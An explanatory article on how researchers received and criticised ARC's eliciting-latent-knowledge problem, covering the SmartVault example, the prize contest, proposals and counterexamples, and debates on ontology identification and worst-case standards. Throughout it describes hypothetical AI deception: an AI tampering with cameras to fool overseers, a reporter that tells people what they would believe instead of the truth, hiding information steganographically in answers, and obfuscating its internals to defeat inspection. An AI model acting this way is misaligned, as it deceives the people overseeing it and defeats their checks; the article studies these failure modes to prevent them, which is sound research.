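# Reception and criticism of the Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK)

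## What did ARC ask, and how did researchers first respond?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them want. The problem is how to train a model to answer honestly about things it has worked out but its overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed it in December 2021. Paul Christiano founded ARC, a small organisation, after leading alignment work on language models at OpenAI. Other researchers had described similar difficulties for about a decade, and ARC credited them. ARC added a worked example and an unusually strict standard for solutions, then offered prize money in early 2022.

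ARC received nearly two hundred proposals within six weeks. Over the next few years, researchers argued about whether ARC had defined the problem well enough to solve and whether anything could meet its standard. Several groups also ran experiments on language models. By late 2026, ARC had moved to a different central problem.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond, a camera, and many sensors and actuators. These can stop even sophisticated burglars if operated in the right combinations. The owner can watch the camera feed but cannot run the machinery, so an AI does. The AI's core component is the predictor, a model that uses the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. People rate the forecast footage, another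 model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts score well.

Many of those action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good. Adding cameras helps up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues were unhappy with this solution because a clever enough plan could still get around them. The owner would also have to keep buying more sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

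To forecast correctly what a hijacked camera will show, the predictor has to represent the hijacking somewhere in its computation. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering, though the meaning of "knows" here was later disputed. ARC therefore imagined adding a second output, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers plain questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The natural way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens. People write down the answers for these cases, and the hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does things nobody understands.

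Two different reporters would pass that training. ARC described them by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator, the reporter ARC wants, finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and converts the result into the human's terms. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has worked out and uses only the footage and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would believe.

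Let T(z) be the answer that the predictor's internal state z supports, and H(v, a) the answer a person would reach from video v and actions a. People can label only the cases they understand, and on those cases H(v, a) = T(z). Any loss that compares the reporter's answers with the labels is therefore the same for the translator and the simulator, so the labels do not determine which one training will find. If a labeller gets a case wrong, the simulator reproduces the error and the translator does not, so the simulator has the lower loss.

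ARC limited the problem to questions with unambiguous answers. Co-author Ajeya Cotra explained this limit in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong. A robber might use technology so strange that no human could follow an account of the theft, but people could still understand that the diamond had left the room, and ARC wanted the AI to report that fact.

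### Builder and breaker

ARC judged proposals by the worst case. A training strategy failed if someone could describe one coherent scenario, however unlikely, in which it produced a dishonest reporter.

Christiano and colleagues turned this rule into a game. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor and the human might each think. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that case, and the breaker looks for a dishonest reporter that the strategy might produce instead. If the breaker finds one, the builder starts again. The vault story is a full round of this game, in which the strategy is training on easy questions, the test case is the two mismatched Bayes nets, and the dishonest reporter is the human simulator.

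Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to run any code, so a round can take an afternoon. This also makes the method easy to misread. ARC's position was that a network could work like a tidy Bayes net for at least some of its reasoning, so a strategy that fails in that case counts as a failure. ARC did not think real networks are that tidy, and it thought their messiness would probably make honesty harder to train. It expected that by the end of 2022 it would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand much better what makes it difficult. Readers disagreed from the start about whether the worst case was the right thing to aim at.

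### The contest

On 3 January 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to submit training strategies by 15 February for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. A strategy could earn $5,000 without solving ELK if it survived every counterexample ARC had published so far, so that defeating it would require a new assumption about the world. ARC reserved the $50,000 prize for a proposal that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to defeat.

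The published counterexamples together described a difficult case in which translating the predictor's concepts into human ones can take any amount of computation, while imitating a human takes little. The predictor may compute what the human will believe before it computes what is true. Once tampering has happened, there may be no later action that reveals it, because the camera and the actuators may now connect only to a convincing simulation. The tampering that people miss may have no recognisable similarity to the clumsy tampering they catch. As a hint, ARC added that better training data would probably not be enough, and that a winning strategy would probably have to penalise something about the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

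By mid-January ARC had received 30 proposals from 25 people, and its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in awards, the largest being $20,000 to Sam Marks. In March, its *ELK prize results* reported a final count of 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for $274,000 in all. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC said the number and quality of entries had surprised it, but also that most followed approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

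That convergence is hard to interpret. It could mean that there are few ideas to find, but some of it surely reflects ARC's influence. The entrants had all studied the same report, which works through a dozen or so strategies, and the judges had told them which directions looked promising.

The largest family of prize-winning proposals, under which ARC listed sixteen people or teams, trains the reporter to be useful to a second AI. It improves on a simpler idea, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. Two worlds could produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, a robber has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator would give the same answers in both worlds, while the direct translator would give different ones. But a dishonest reporter can also vary its answers, by using the predictor's state as a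 random seed to pick any possible world that fits the footage and then describing that world.

So the contestants asked for variation that carries useful information. They proposed passing the reporter's answers to a second model, giving it a task such as guessing the predictor's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), and rewarding the reporter when the second model does well. A true account of events in the vault should help a lot, while a description of a randomly chosen world should help very little, especially if the second model has limited computing power to decode it.

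ARC first replied that a reporter could use steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. A reporter can encode a lot of information in its choice of phrasing without changing what an answer means. It can also pick questions the human can't answer and use "yes" and "no" as code. ARC thought this channel was so easy to use that it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that failed because of it. Better proposals closed the channel by limiting answers to a few fixed options and requiring answers to different questions to be consistent.

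To defeat those entries, ARC researchers needed a harder case. Some facts, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, are independent of everything else the human can ask about, so a reporter can give any answer about them without contradicting itself. A designer can ban questions about the moon. But in a vault where tampering is possible, many relevant facts are also independent of the footage, including whether tampering has occurred. A reporter under pressure to transmit information would use its answer about tampering to encode one more bit. ARC conceded that this assumes a reporter can do such encoding efficiently, which may often be false. Under the worst-case rule, one imaginable world where the proposal fails is enough to defeat it, but that does little to settle whether the method would help with a real system.

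Marks's proposal, the only winner in its family, uses time. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the undisturbed room, and then takes the diamond. The screen takes 1 second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it. The world is almost the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, and the direct translator gives almost the same answers for both. The human simulator reports a missing diamond on the first nine attempts and a safe one on the tenth. This jump can happen because the simulator in effect runs the map from world to footage backwards, and the inverse of a continuous function need not be continuous.

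This suggests penalising the reporter if its answers are far apart in cases where the predictor's activations are close together. The difficulty is in defining "close together". ARC imagined a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but greatly changes the world it describes. For that predictor, an honest reporter's answers would change sharply, so the penalty would favour the simulator. One could require the predictor to use a smoother representation, but ARC doubted that one always exists. The world itself is not smooth in the needed way, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can put the ball somewhere quite different a few seconds later. Neither ARC nor any entrant had found a definition of continuity that reliably favoured honesty.

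ARC was less confident about a third family of proposals, which compress the predictor's state so that it can still be used to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. A simulator would then lack the footage it needs to work out what a human would believe. ARC's counterexample is a compressor that first works out what a human would believe and then encodes the truth relative to that. A naive version would have to enumerate every possible world, and ARC said it did not know whether the approach was computationally feasible.

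### The explainers

Luk27182 (2022), in *A bite sized introduction to ELK*, put ARC's report at a hundred pages and guessed that its length was one of the biggest things keeping people away. Several writers produced shorter versions in 2022.

Variengien (2022), in *Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies*, explained the problem without jargon, as a fable. King Croesus hires the three-headed dog Cerberus to guard his gold from thieving birds. One head predicts what a map of the cave will look like after each action, one answers the king's questions and one predicts what will please him. The fable's most useful analogy compares training the question-answering head to drawing a ball blindfolded from a jar, where green balls are direct translators and red balls are human simulators. Better training data changes what is in the jar, whereas a penalty on, say, slow answers changes which part of the jar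 the king draws from. Under the worst-case standard, the plan fails if even one red ball is within reach.

LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page, an index of about a hundred posts, lists two more posts from that summer. Marius Hobbhahn's summary of June 2022 condensed the report's strategies, their counterexamples and the contest's winning families of proposals into one much shorter document. It compared the problem to that of a political leader whose advisers have all become yes-men. Rubi Hudson's post of July 2022 reconstructed a single prize-winning idea, by the AI researcher Abram Demski. Demski had published the idea in a post that he himself called somewhat disorganised.

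Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) proposes testing a reporter on hypotheticals. The reporter must be able to alter the predictor's state so that the predictor reasons as if, for example, a robber had taken the diamond. It then answers further questions from the altered state, without being told that the state is hypothetical, and people check whether its answers are consistent. Hudson explained why this should be difficult even for a simulator that understands the predictor well. The people asking chose the hypothetical, so they know the diamond has gone. A simulator that works only from the footage will model somebody who does not know, and its answers will reveal this. Demski also supplied a counterexample, in which a reporter could use part of the predictor's state to record which hypothetical it is in, and then simulate a human who has read that record.

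In July 2022, Scott Alexander brought ELK to a much wider readership with *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* on Astral Codex Ten. He began with a simple language model which, asked what happens when you break a mirror, may answer that the mirror is broken. A more advanced model may answer that you get seven years of bad luck, because such sentences tend to end that way in human writing. If a developer marks answers right or wrong and trains the model on those marks, it may learn to tell the truth, or it may learn to say what the developer believes. If the developer has marked even one answer wrongly, only the second rule fits all the data. That rule is the human simulator, and explaining it with a language model instead of a vault made the problem look much less exotic.

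Alexander then went through three of ARC's own rounds. In the first, a skilled operator stages thefts that would fool any observer and labels them truthfully. This rules out a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates the operator, which will still be wrong about tricks the operator can't imagine. The second penalises complexity, on the theory that looking up an answer is simpler than simulating a mind. But if the predictor tracks every atom separately, finding "the diamond" in its records may be more complicated than the simulation. For the third, Alexander compared the reporter to an interpreter of Chinese whom a client suspects of making things up. The client plays a recording in Klingon to see whether the interpreter keeps translating. Similarly, ARC could penalise reporters that work equally well with many different predictors. But a dishonest reporter can pass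 this test by memorising the predictor it belongs to and producing gibberish for any other.

Alexander admitted that many of these objections would seem speculative or bizarre to readers. He also reported that in April 2022, after about nine months of work on the problem, ARC's Mark Xu estimated the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three.

### What readers made of it

LessWrong asks its users to review older posts, and the reviews and comments under the Alignment Research Center's announcement are the best record of how readers received the report. They come from people who cared enough to write, so they are little help in understanding those who gave up early.

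One reviewer had entered the contest soon after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety. ELK gave such newcomers a concrete problem to work on when alignment had few. People held weekend retreats on it and traded training strategies over lunch, and many junior researchers used it to test whether they were suited to theoretical work. The reviewer guessed that at least a hundred people had engaged with it, and quite plausibly more than five hundred. Another reviewer ranked the report among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community, partly because it had focused so much attention on one problem at once. The first reviewer thought this focus also had a drawback, since people do less independent thinking when they all work on the same problem.

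Most of the complaints were about how the report explained its ideas. The contest entrant found it long and dense, and compared it to a paper with no introduction or discussion section. People in Berkeley kept asking whether ELK was all of alignment or part of it, where the all-knowing predictor would come from, and whether the reporter would itself need to be dangerously capable. A third reviewer thought the report far too important to leave out of the review, but admitted giving up on it after the first few pages.

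The most revealing comments came from Ben Pace, who said in one of them that he had wanted to feature the report on the site. Christiano's earlier posts had each seemed to him like one part of an unknown whole, which the report finally presented. Pace later added under that comment, "I am now much more confused about what ELK says or means." Replying to the reviewer who had struggled to get into the report, he said that ELK does not stand well on its own as an introduction, and referred readers to Christiano's earlier essay on research methodology. Pace may have become more confused simply because he had thought harder about the problem over a year or more. But his confusion is hard to square with the praise for ELK as a clear, shared problem, since people can work from the same example and still understand differently what it is an example of.

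### What a solution was for

In December 2022, a year after the report came out, a LessWrong user asked what ARC would do with a solution in the thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* (2022). Christiano replied that ARC hoped to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If the overseers know everything the model knows, this is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings. If the model knows more, ELK supplies the missing facts so people can judge what an action would do.

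That leaves the judging to people, and another participant asked what happens when people's values are bad or in conflict. The reply on ARC's behalf was that an aligned AI should give people the time and safety to work out what they want, and keep their options open while they do. ARC was not trying to replace moral deliberation with a machine.

Another commenter in the thread pointed to a more ambitious scheme in the report. With ELK, a person could find out what would happen to them over the next 24 hours under each of an AI's plans, and so choose which near-future version of themselves to trust with the next decision. That later self would choose a successor in the same way, and the chain would eventually reach someone wise enough to judge consequences that nobody today could evaluate. Each choice requires honest answers only to local, ordinary questions, which is why ARC thought a narrow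 form of ELK might accomplish a lot.

Another commenter was less sure that the narrow form of ELK would stay narrow. In this commenter's view, ELK is one component of getting good human feedback, and how much it includes depends on what counts as reporting a fact. If the human must come to understand the fact correctly, then ELK includes most of the hard work of alignment, and only a simple wrapper around it is left to build.

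## Is the problem well posed?

A model can report a fact in human terms only if something in its picture of the world corresponds to the words in the question. Alignment researchers call the search for that correspondence ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world. *Ontology identification*, a reference page on LessWrong, introduces the idea with an imaginary machine built to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers can define "diamond" precisely and needn't explain human values to the machine, but they still have to find diamond in a model of physics that the machine developed itself and that may not describe matter in terms of atoms.

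ARC asked for a map of this kind between the predictor's model and the human's. Over the following year, several readers questioned whether a single correct map exists.

### The same diamond

A reader commenting on the Alignment Research Center's announcement distinguished two ways people could fail to judge a plan. They might know exactly what would count as a theft but be unable to see it on camera. Or the world might become so strange that, even with all the facts, they would have to think further about what the answer should be.

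ARC's Mark Xu replied that ARC called a question unambiguous if it has a definite answer in every state of the world. He thought that "Does the vault contain a diamond?" was such a question, even if a thief has left a fake or released nanobots that filter everything the owner sees. He suggested treating this as an empirical claim about diamonds.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that the sameness of a diamond is "out there in the diamond". People judge sameness using their own rough model of the world, and the details of that model seldom matter in ordinary life. They could matter a great deal once an AI is searching through huge numbers of plans, because some plans will exploit those details. One might, for example, replace the diamond's atoms one at a time. Steiner was happy for ARC to pick out judgements that people make competently and elicit the relevant knowledge, but worried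 that ARC would assume people were competent at every judgement of interest until something went wrong.

Ramana Kumar objected to Xu's distinction between what is true and what anyone could detect. He argued that if no set of observations could tell people whether the diamond is there, then its presence is also ambiguous. He added that this depends heavily on which observations count. Disabling the nanobots and then looking is also an observation, but it may be impossible to do.

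Paul Christiano replied with a toy universe in which we understand exactly which features of the world normally cause people to believe a diamond is there. We could then check whether those features are still present after the robbery, even if no sequence of actions would let anyone inside the universe find out. This seems enough to answer Kumar, because it describes a fact that is settled but undiscoverable. It is less effective against Steiner, because somebody has to choose which features matter, and that choice makes the atom-by-atom replacement difficult.

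Christiano admitted that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but he was comfortable without one because ARC used the idea to judge counterexamples, and the algorithms were failing in cases that nobody would call borderline. This is a good defence of ARC's rejections, since a breaker needs only one clear failure. But a builder's strategy must give honest answers in every unambiguous case, so a claim of success depends on where those cases end. Christiano allowed for this when he said that precise definitions might help in finding a solution, even if ARC could reject bad proposals without them.

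### What the predictor knows

Christiano and colleagues put the word "knows" in quotation marks when they stated the problem. Their rough test was that a model knows a fact if some feature of its computation is robustly correlated with that fact.

An exchange under the announcement describes a case where this test can give an awkward result. In it, the AI has connected the vault's camera and actuators to a box that simulates an untouched vault. From then on, a predictor will make the same forecasts whether it represents the box or a real, untouched vault. One commenter concluded that the predictor no longer has any latent knowledge of the difference. The reply was that the model knows about the tampering because it caused the tampering and had to reason about it to predict the change. On that account, the knowledge lies in how the predictor reached its present state, and a reporter that reads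 only that state could miss it.

Abram Demski thought that solving ELK might require a proper definition of knowledge. In *ELK Thought Dump* he tried one from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true.

The difficulty is how to read "would". Demski believed that Nozick had counterfactuals in mind, and one way to evaluate a counterfactual is to intervene to change the fact and see whether the belief changes. Demski tested this causal reading on a row of dominoes. The predictor sees someone push the first domino and knows that nothing will interfere with the chain, so it surely knows that the last domino will fall. If someone then intervenes by holding the last domino upright, the predictor still expects it to fall, because all of its information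 is about the start of the chain. It would believe this even if it were false, so on the causal reading it never knew that the last domino would fall.

Conditional probability avoids this result. Let F mean that the last domino falls and B that the predictor expects it to. Suppose that someone pushes the first domino in half of all runs, that the predictor always sees whether this happens, and that nothing interferes. We look at the runs in which the last domino stayed up, rather than intervening. Nobody pushed the first domino in any of them, and the predictor never expected a fall, so P(B | not F) = 0. In the other runs the predictor always expected the fall, so P(B | F) = 1 and its belief tracks the truth, as it should.

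Demski then simplified the definition for use in ELK by keeping only the two "would" conditions, which he combined into a high correlation between a fact and the reporter's statement of it. He left out the others because overseers cannot check whether a hidden fact is true, and finding out what the predictor believes is the original problem. The correlation depends on which cases are counted, and Demski warned against confusing the training cases with those that arise once the system is running. On correctly labelled training cases, the human simulator tracks the truth as well as an honest reporter does. His definition describes what a trustworthy reporter would do, but people still have no way to measure the correlation in the cases they cannot check.

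Demski's proposal for building a reporter has a related difficulty. He distinguished first-person language, such as "left", from third-person language, such as "west", which other people can use without knowing which way the speaker is facing. He imagined a third-person model that assigns probabilities both to events in the world and to everything that happens inside the predictor. People can understand some of these events, such as "the diamond is in the vault". Translating the predictor's internal state z then means computing P(diamond in vault | z).

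This works only if the third-person model already covers the concepts the predictor might be using. If the predictor has arrived at an unfamiliar physics, the model must include worlds with that physics and assign a probability to their containing a diamond in a vault. Demski conceded that this requires solving a problem of translation between ontologies before the translator can run. He also could not say how to set the right limit on the model's reasoning. A model that could work out every logical consequence of z would report things the predictor had never worked out, whereas ELK aims to extract only what the predictor knows.

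He still valued the proposal as a target because it gave him some idea of what a correct translation would be. He also considered using the humans' own probabilities, which amounts to asking what people would conclude if they could study z for as long as they liked. He called this "a bit absurd", since it is close to telling people to solve the problem by thinking hard. But if people would never come to prefer another reporter, even after unlimited reflection, they could never have good reason to trust it. This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody can say what ELK requires, at least for readers who trust human reasoning that far.

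A commenter suggested measuring an agent's knowledge by what it can achieve. To compare Alice's knowledge with Bob's, one would give Bob's preferences to Alice and see how well she does by his standards. Another participant pointed out that this assumes we can already change an agent's goals while leaving its beliefs alone. So this definition also requires someone to have located the beliefs first.

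### Cheap truth

In November 2022, the LessWrong user c.trout argued that it would not be enough to guarantee that the reporter translates the predictor's state faithfully and never changes the result to please its teacher. In c.trout's view, training would still have to choose the dictionary used for the translation.

The argument uses model theory, the branch of logic that studies how the truth of sentences depends on what their words refer to. Here the sentences are the teacher's answers, and their words can refer to parts of the predictor's network. Training is a search for a match between words and parts that makes the teacher's answers true, and "diamond" need not end up matched to the predictor's representation of diamonds. Suppose the teacher labels four runs and reports a diamond in runs 1, 2 and 4. Any internal feature that is active in exactly those runs fits the labels, even if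 it represents eggs. If the teacher was wrong about run 4, the egg feature fits the labels better than the diamond feature does.

c.trout accepted that more labels and a penalty on complexity would remove many accidental matches. A more stubborn problem is a reporter that works out what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation of the network that makes it true. Logicians construct interpretations to order all the time. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation. The theorem does not guarantee that a given finite network has enough parts to supply one, but this reporter can use a new dictionary for every question, which makes its task much easier. It is a human simulator with an extra step, and it technically satisfies the guarantee of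 honest translation. Later experiments on language models ran into a simpler form of the problem, when probes meant to find truth found other features.

c.trout thought people working on ELK had confused an interpreter, which reports what the predictor believes, including its mistakes, with a truth reporter, which reports what is true. A truth reporter could require better science than the predictor's. If the predictor is wrong about the vault, a truth reporter will describe the vault correctly without telling the owner what the predictor expects. c.trout considered an interpreter the more tractable goal, and possibly all that people need to check whether an AI is trying to do what they want.

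An interpreter can still leave out something important. In 1763, people did not know that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an owner that year has a lump of jadeite, jadeite is what matters for human flourishing, and the AI is evaluating a plan that would turn the lump into nephrite. The interpreter would answer yes if asked whether the jade is still in the vault. c.trout wanted it to add a warning whenever its answer would depend on how people later refined their concepts. Such a warning would also help with Steiner's borderline cases, but the interpreter would have to identify which refinements people might make.

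ARC's own definition answers part of this criticism. The direct translator was always supposed to say what the predictor's state implies, which makes it an interpreter. Demski's test on hypotheticals also gives some protection against a scrambled dictionary, and c.trout noted it as an exception to the general neglect of the predictor's structure. If "diamond" refers to the egg feature, altering the predictor's state so that "the diamond is gone" will change what it predicts about eggs, and its answers about the empty pedestal will make no sense. Structure is a limited guide to meaning, though, since somebody might mistake an unlabeled model of the solar system for a model of an atom. c.trout therefore proposed training the reporter on the answers of researchers who reverse-engineer networks, and following each of the predictor's concepts from when it first appears in training.

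### If a safe method took one step

In *Implications of automated ontology identification* (February 2022), Alex Flint and co-authors supposed that someone had solved ELK and asked what would follow. They began with a question that has a yes-or-no answer in every one of a set of cases, C. Within C is an easy set, E, which people can recognise and answer perfectly. For the vault, E might contain the plans that use only one actuator. An automatic method takes a predictor and labelled cases from E and produces a reporter, which must meet two conditions:

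- It never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", although it may say "no" when the true answer is "yes".
- It says "yes" in at least one case outside E.

The method is also allowed to assume that the predictor computes something useful, meaning that a simple function of its internal record would satisfy both conditions.

Since the reporter's "yes" is never wrong, each new "yes" is a correctly labelled case that people could not have labelled themselves. Adding these cases to the training data enlarges E. The method can then be repeated with another predictor, perhaps trained on different sensors. A system that outputs "yes" whenever any of its reporters does will also never be wrong when it outputs "yes". The process can stop only when E fills C or when nobody can find another useful predictor. If useful predictors are always available, the process can end only with a system that answers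 every case in C correctly.

Flint and co-authors doubted this because they thought people rely on their values when they extend a concept to new situations. At a paragliding event, for example, the organisers had sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed when a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without the local licence. The organisers could sensibly have extended the categories in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. To answer every strange case as people would want, a system would need to know about such purposes, but its training data contained only answers to objective questions. Having the system stop before its concepts break down doesn't help either, because recognising that point also requires understanding what people want from the concepts.

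The authors said they had no formal proof of impossibility and had not shown that the repeated process would reach its stopping point. Several commenters objected that repetition cannot create information missing from the original labels. The authors agreed, and explained that they were using the repetition to show that something was wrong with the assumptions. How much information the original labels contain remained an open question.

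One of the more damaging comments described a rule for classifying essays that removes a single trailing space from an essay and then tries again. Each round correctly classifies some essays that the previous round could not, and the rounds can continue forever, but the result is only a classifier that ignores trailing spaces. A method can therefore always take another safe step without making any interesting progress. ARC accepted this and suggested that it might need a stronger condition, such as solving a fixed percentage of the remaining cases.

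The argument also depends on perfect reliability. A commenter imagined a vault with 20 on-off actuators, which gives about a million possible states, half of them safe. If the method adds safe states one at a time and makes a mistake once in every 1,024 additions, the chance of labelling all of them correctly is less than 1 in 10^222. The authors proposed training several predictors on different kinds of sensor data and accepting only cases where they all agree. Another commenter replied that no two sets of sensor data are completely independent, so the predictors could share errors.

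The most serious objection is that the scope of C seems to change. As first defined, C contains only cases in which the question has an objective answer, but in the later discussion of values it seems to include cases in which "the vault" no longer has a clear meaning. If C leaves those cases out, a perfect system need not know how people would extend the concept. If C includes them, there was never much reason to believe that useful predictors would always be available. Another commenter proposed letting the reporter answer "ambiguous", so that an AI looking for a plan that clearly keeps the diamond safe could avoid the unclear cases.

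The authors replied with a hypothetical plan in which robotic surgery turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog appears perfectly healthy but starves, because it can no longer digest any food on Earth. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond, so it is hard to see how a system would learn that mirroring a dog goes too far unless it knew what people value in dogs. This is a good example of how a reporter could extend "healthy" too far. But the authors also said that people would discover the problem if they thought to ask whether the dog could eat. That question has a plain answer, so much of the difficulty is in knowing what to ask.

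c.trout later described a different danger in letting a system refine human concepts by itself. Suppose the owner lives at a time when people do not distinguish moonshine from water, and keeps a bottle of moonshine in the vault. A robber replaces it with a bottle of actual water. When the owner asks whether the "bottle of water" is still there, a reporter using the refined concept says yes. Its answer is true in its own vocabulary and misleading in the owner's.

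### Whether the concepts should match

Flint and co-authors had discussed their argument with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who was more hopeful that human and AI concepts would match. According to *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's work, his central hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. In February 2022, Wentworth explained what this would mean for the vault.

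Wentworth treats the predictor as a probability distribution over video frames, given the AI's actions. He looks for a summary of the frames such that, given the summary, most frames give almost no further information about one another. A small flaw in the diamond appears in many frames, so it belongs in the summary, while something visible only in frames 192 and 193 does not. If a robber puts up a screen showing a diamond without the flaw, the early frames no longer help to predict the flaw in later ones, which indicates that the "diamond" in the later frames is a different object. This method needs no human labels, so a teacher's labelling mistakes cannot distort the result.

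The test needs the fake to be imperfect, because a perfect simulation would copy the flaw. It also applies to what the predictor represents, and Wentworth pointed out that an efficient predictor might not compute what happens behind the screen at all. He hoped that one could then find out by running the predictor's implicit model of the world forward. This raises the same question Demski faced when deciding how much reasoning a translator should do, which is whether the result would count as something the predictor already knew. Wentworth's method was also unfinished, since it mixed the diamond, the walls and the lighting into one summary and he did not yet know how to separate them. *Natural Abstractions* formally proves several of his theoretical results but criticises the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

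If Wentworth is right, "diamond" may refer to much the same thing in both models, which would make ontology identification easier than ARC feared. "Healthy" is less likely to refer to the same thing in both, because what counts as a healthy dog depends partly on what people want for the dog.

### Missing answers and difficult ones

Among the objections, Steiner's most clearly identifies questions without an answer. If a plan replaces a diamond atom by atom, people may have to decide whether to call the result the same diamond, and an AI cannot report a decision that nobody has made. A similar gap arises in Demski's work when a predictor has all the premises for a conclusion but has never drawn it. ARC's correlation test does not settle whether the predictor "knows" the conclusion, and people could reasonably define the word either way.

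Neither gap affects the case of an ordinary theft that the predictor had to represent to forecast the footage. The question has an answer in that case, and c.trout's scrambled dictionaries show only that labels may fail to select the reporter that gives it. The argument about repeated steps shows that a perfect guarantee would be very demanding, but it gives no reason to think the answer is missing unless C includes cases like Steiner's. ARC had already excluded those cases, though it didn't say exactly where they begin.

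## Can it be solved in the worst case?

ARC judged proposals by how they perform in the worst case, even for questions that plainly have an answer. One LessWrong reviewer thought this was the wrong test and wanted to rank proposals by how much they reduce risk. A method that works on most of the networks people are likely to build would then rank well, even if someone could invent a network that defeats it.

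Christiano defended focusing on the worst case as a way of choosing what to work on. He thought researchers should try to solve the hardest difficulty they could describe concretely, and not give up on an approach until they saw exactly where it got stuck. He also expected the research to help in practice even if the worst case proved impossible to solve. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), he welcomed experiments partly because they might produce a method that worked on realistic large networks, even if it didn't work at every scale.

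ARC's standard also requires that an honest system not need much more computing power than a dishonest one. One of the report's authors explained in a comment that, with enough computing power, it did seem possible to get honest answers by "doing science" on the problem. So a method could work with enough computing power, or on ordinary networks, and still not solve ELK in ARC's sense. ARC expected toy versions to be easy, such as a small grid world where a diamond sits on a pressure plate. In a world that simple, there is little reason to think a human simulator would be easier to learn than a direct translator.

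### A simulator in disguise

Some contest entrants hoped to detect the human simulator by examining its internals. A simulator has to work out what a person would believe, so it presumably contains something like a model of a person. The Alignment Research Center's contest results describe several ways to look for one. For example, a second AI could try to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, or the trainers could measure how much they had to alter the reporter before it predicted people well. The trainers would then penalise any reporter that made either task easy. Honest reporters also match human answers on the labelled cases, so the test has to use something other than those answers, such as the guesses people make when unsure.

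ARC's counterexample is a simulator whose workings are hidden. Many cryptographers think any program can be rewritten to give the same outputs while its code reveals nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. They call this indistinguishability obfuscation. A simulator rewritten this way would still output what a human would believe, but its activations would not help the second AI. Much weaker scrambling would defeat the actual proposals.

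Scrambling makes a simulator more complicated. But if simulating a person is far easier than translating the predictor's concepts, a scrambled simulator may still be simpler and faster than the direct translator. A penalty on complexity or running time would then favour the simulator. Scrambling also defeats a proposal to penalise reporters that someone could easily adapt to work with other predictors.

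ARC gave these proposals only honourable mentions. ARC did not show that training would find a hidden simulator, but the penalty itself rewards simulators that are hard to read, so training would not have to find one by luck.

### Whether the worst case was bad enough

In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, criticised ELK from the opposite direction because he thought ARC had missed the hardest part of the problem. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, he asked whether each plan would survive what he called the sharp left turn, when an AI's capabilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its alignment does not.

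Soares wrote his discussion of ELK as a conversation with an imaginary version of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting people. In the imagined plan, developers train a reporter alongside the AI, and the reporter warns them when the AI begins to contemplate deception. Another system uses that knowledge to bring out the bad behaviour so that further training can remove it.

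Soares had two objections. The first was that an AI's most important gains might not come from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Humans accumulated technological knowledge in their culture rather than their genes, and if an AI improved in a similar way, developers might not be able to train out the resulting behaviour quickly.

The second was that the AI's concepts might quickly become impossible for the reporter to interpret. Soares imagined someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution. Their tools for decoding the visual cortex work well as far as the primates, but aren't much help once one species invents language and starts to reason about topology. A reporter that did keep up with the AI would have to be very capable itself, and developers would need a way to keep it honest through the same sudden change.

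Christiano replied in the comments that he often thought about gains from outside gradient descent, such as a network running its own search for good strategies or deliberately changing how it thinks. He considered an internal search similar to training, with the added difficulty that the outer training process would have to teach the network to align that search. He thought an AI that was already aligned would try to stay aligned as it changed its thinking, though it might fail. He said some of these problems were real but did not think any ruled out ARC's approach.

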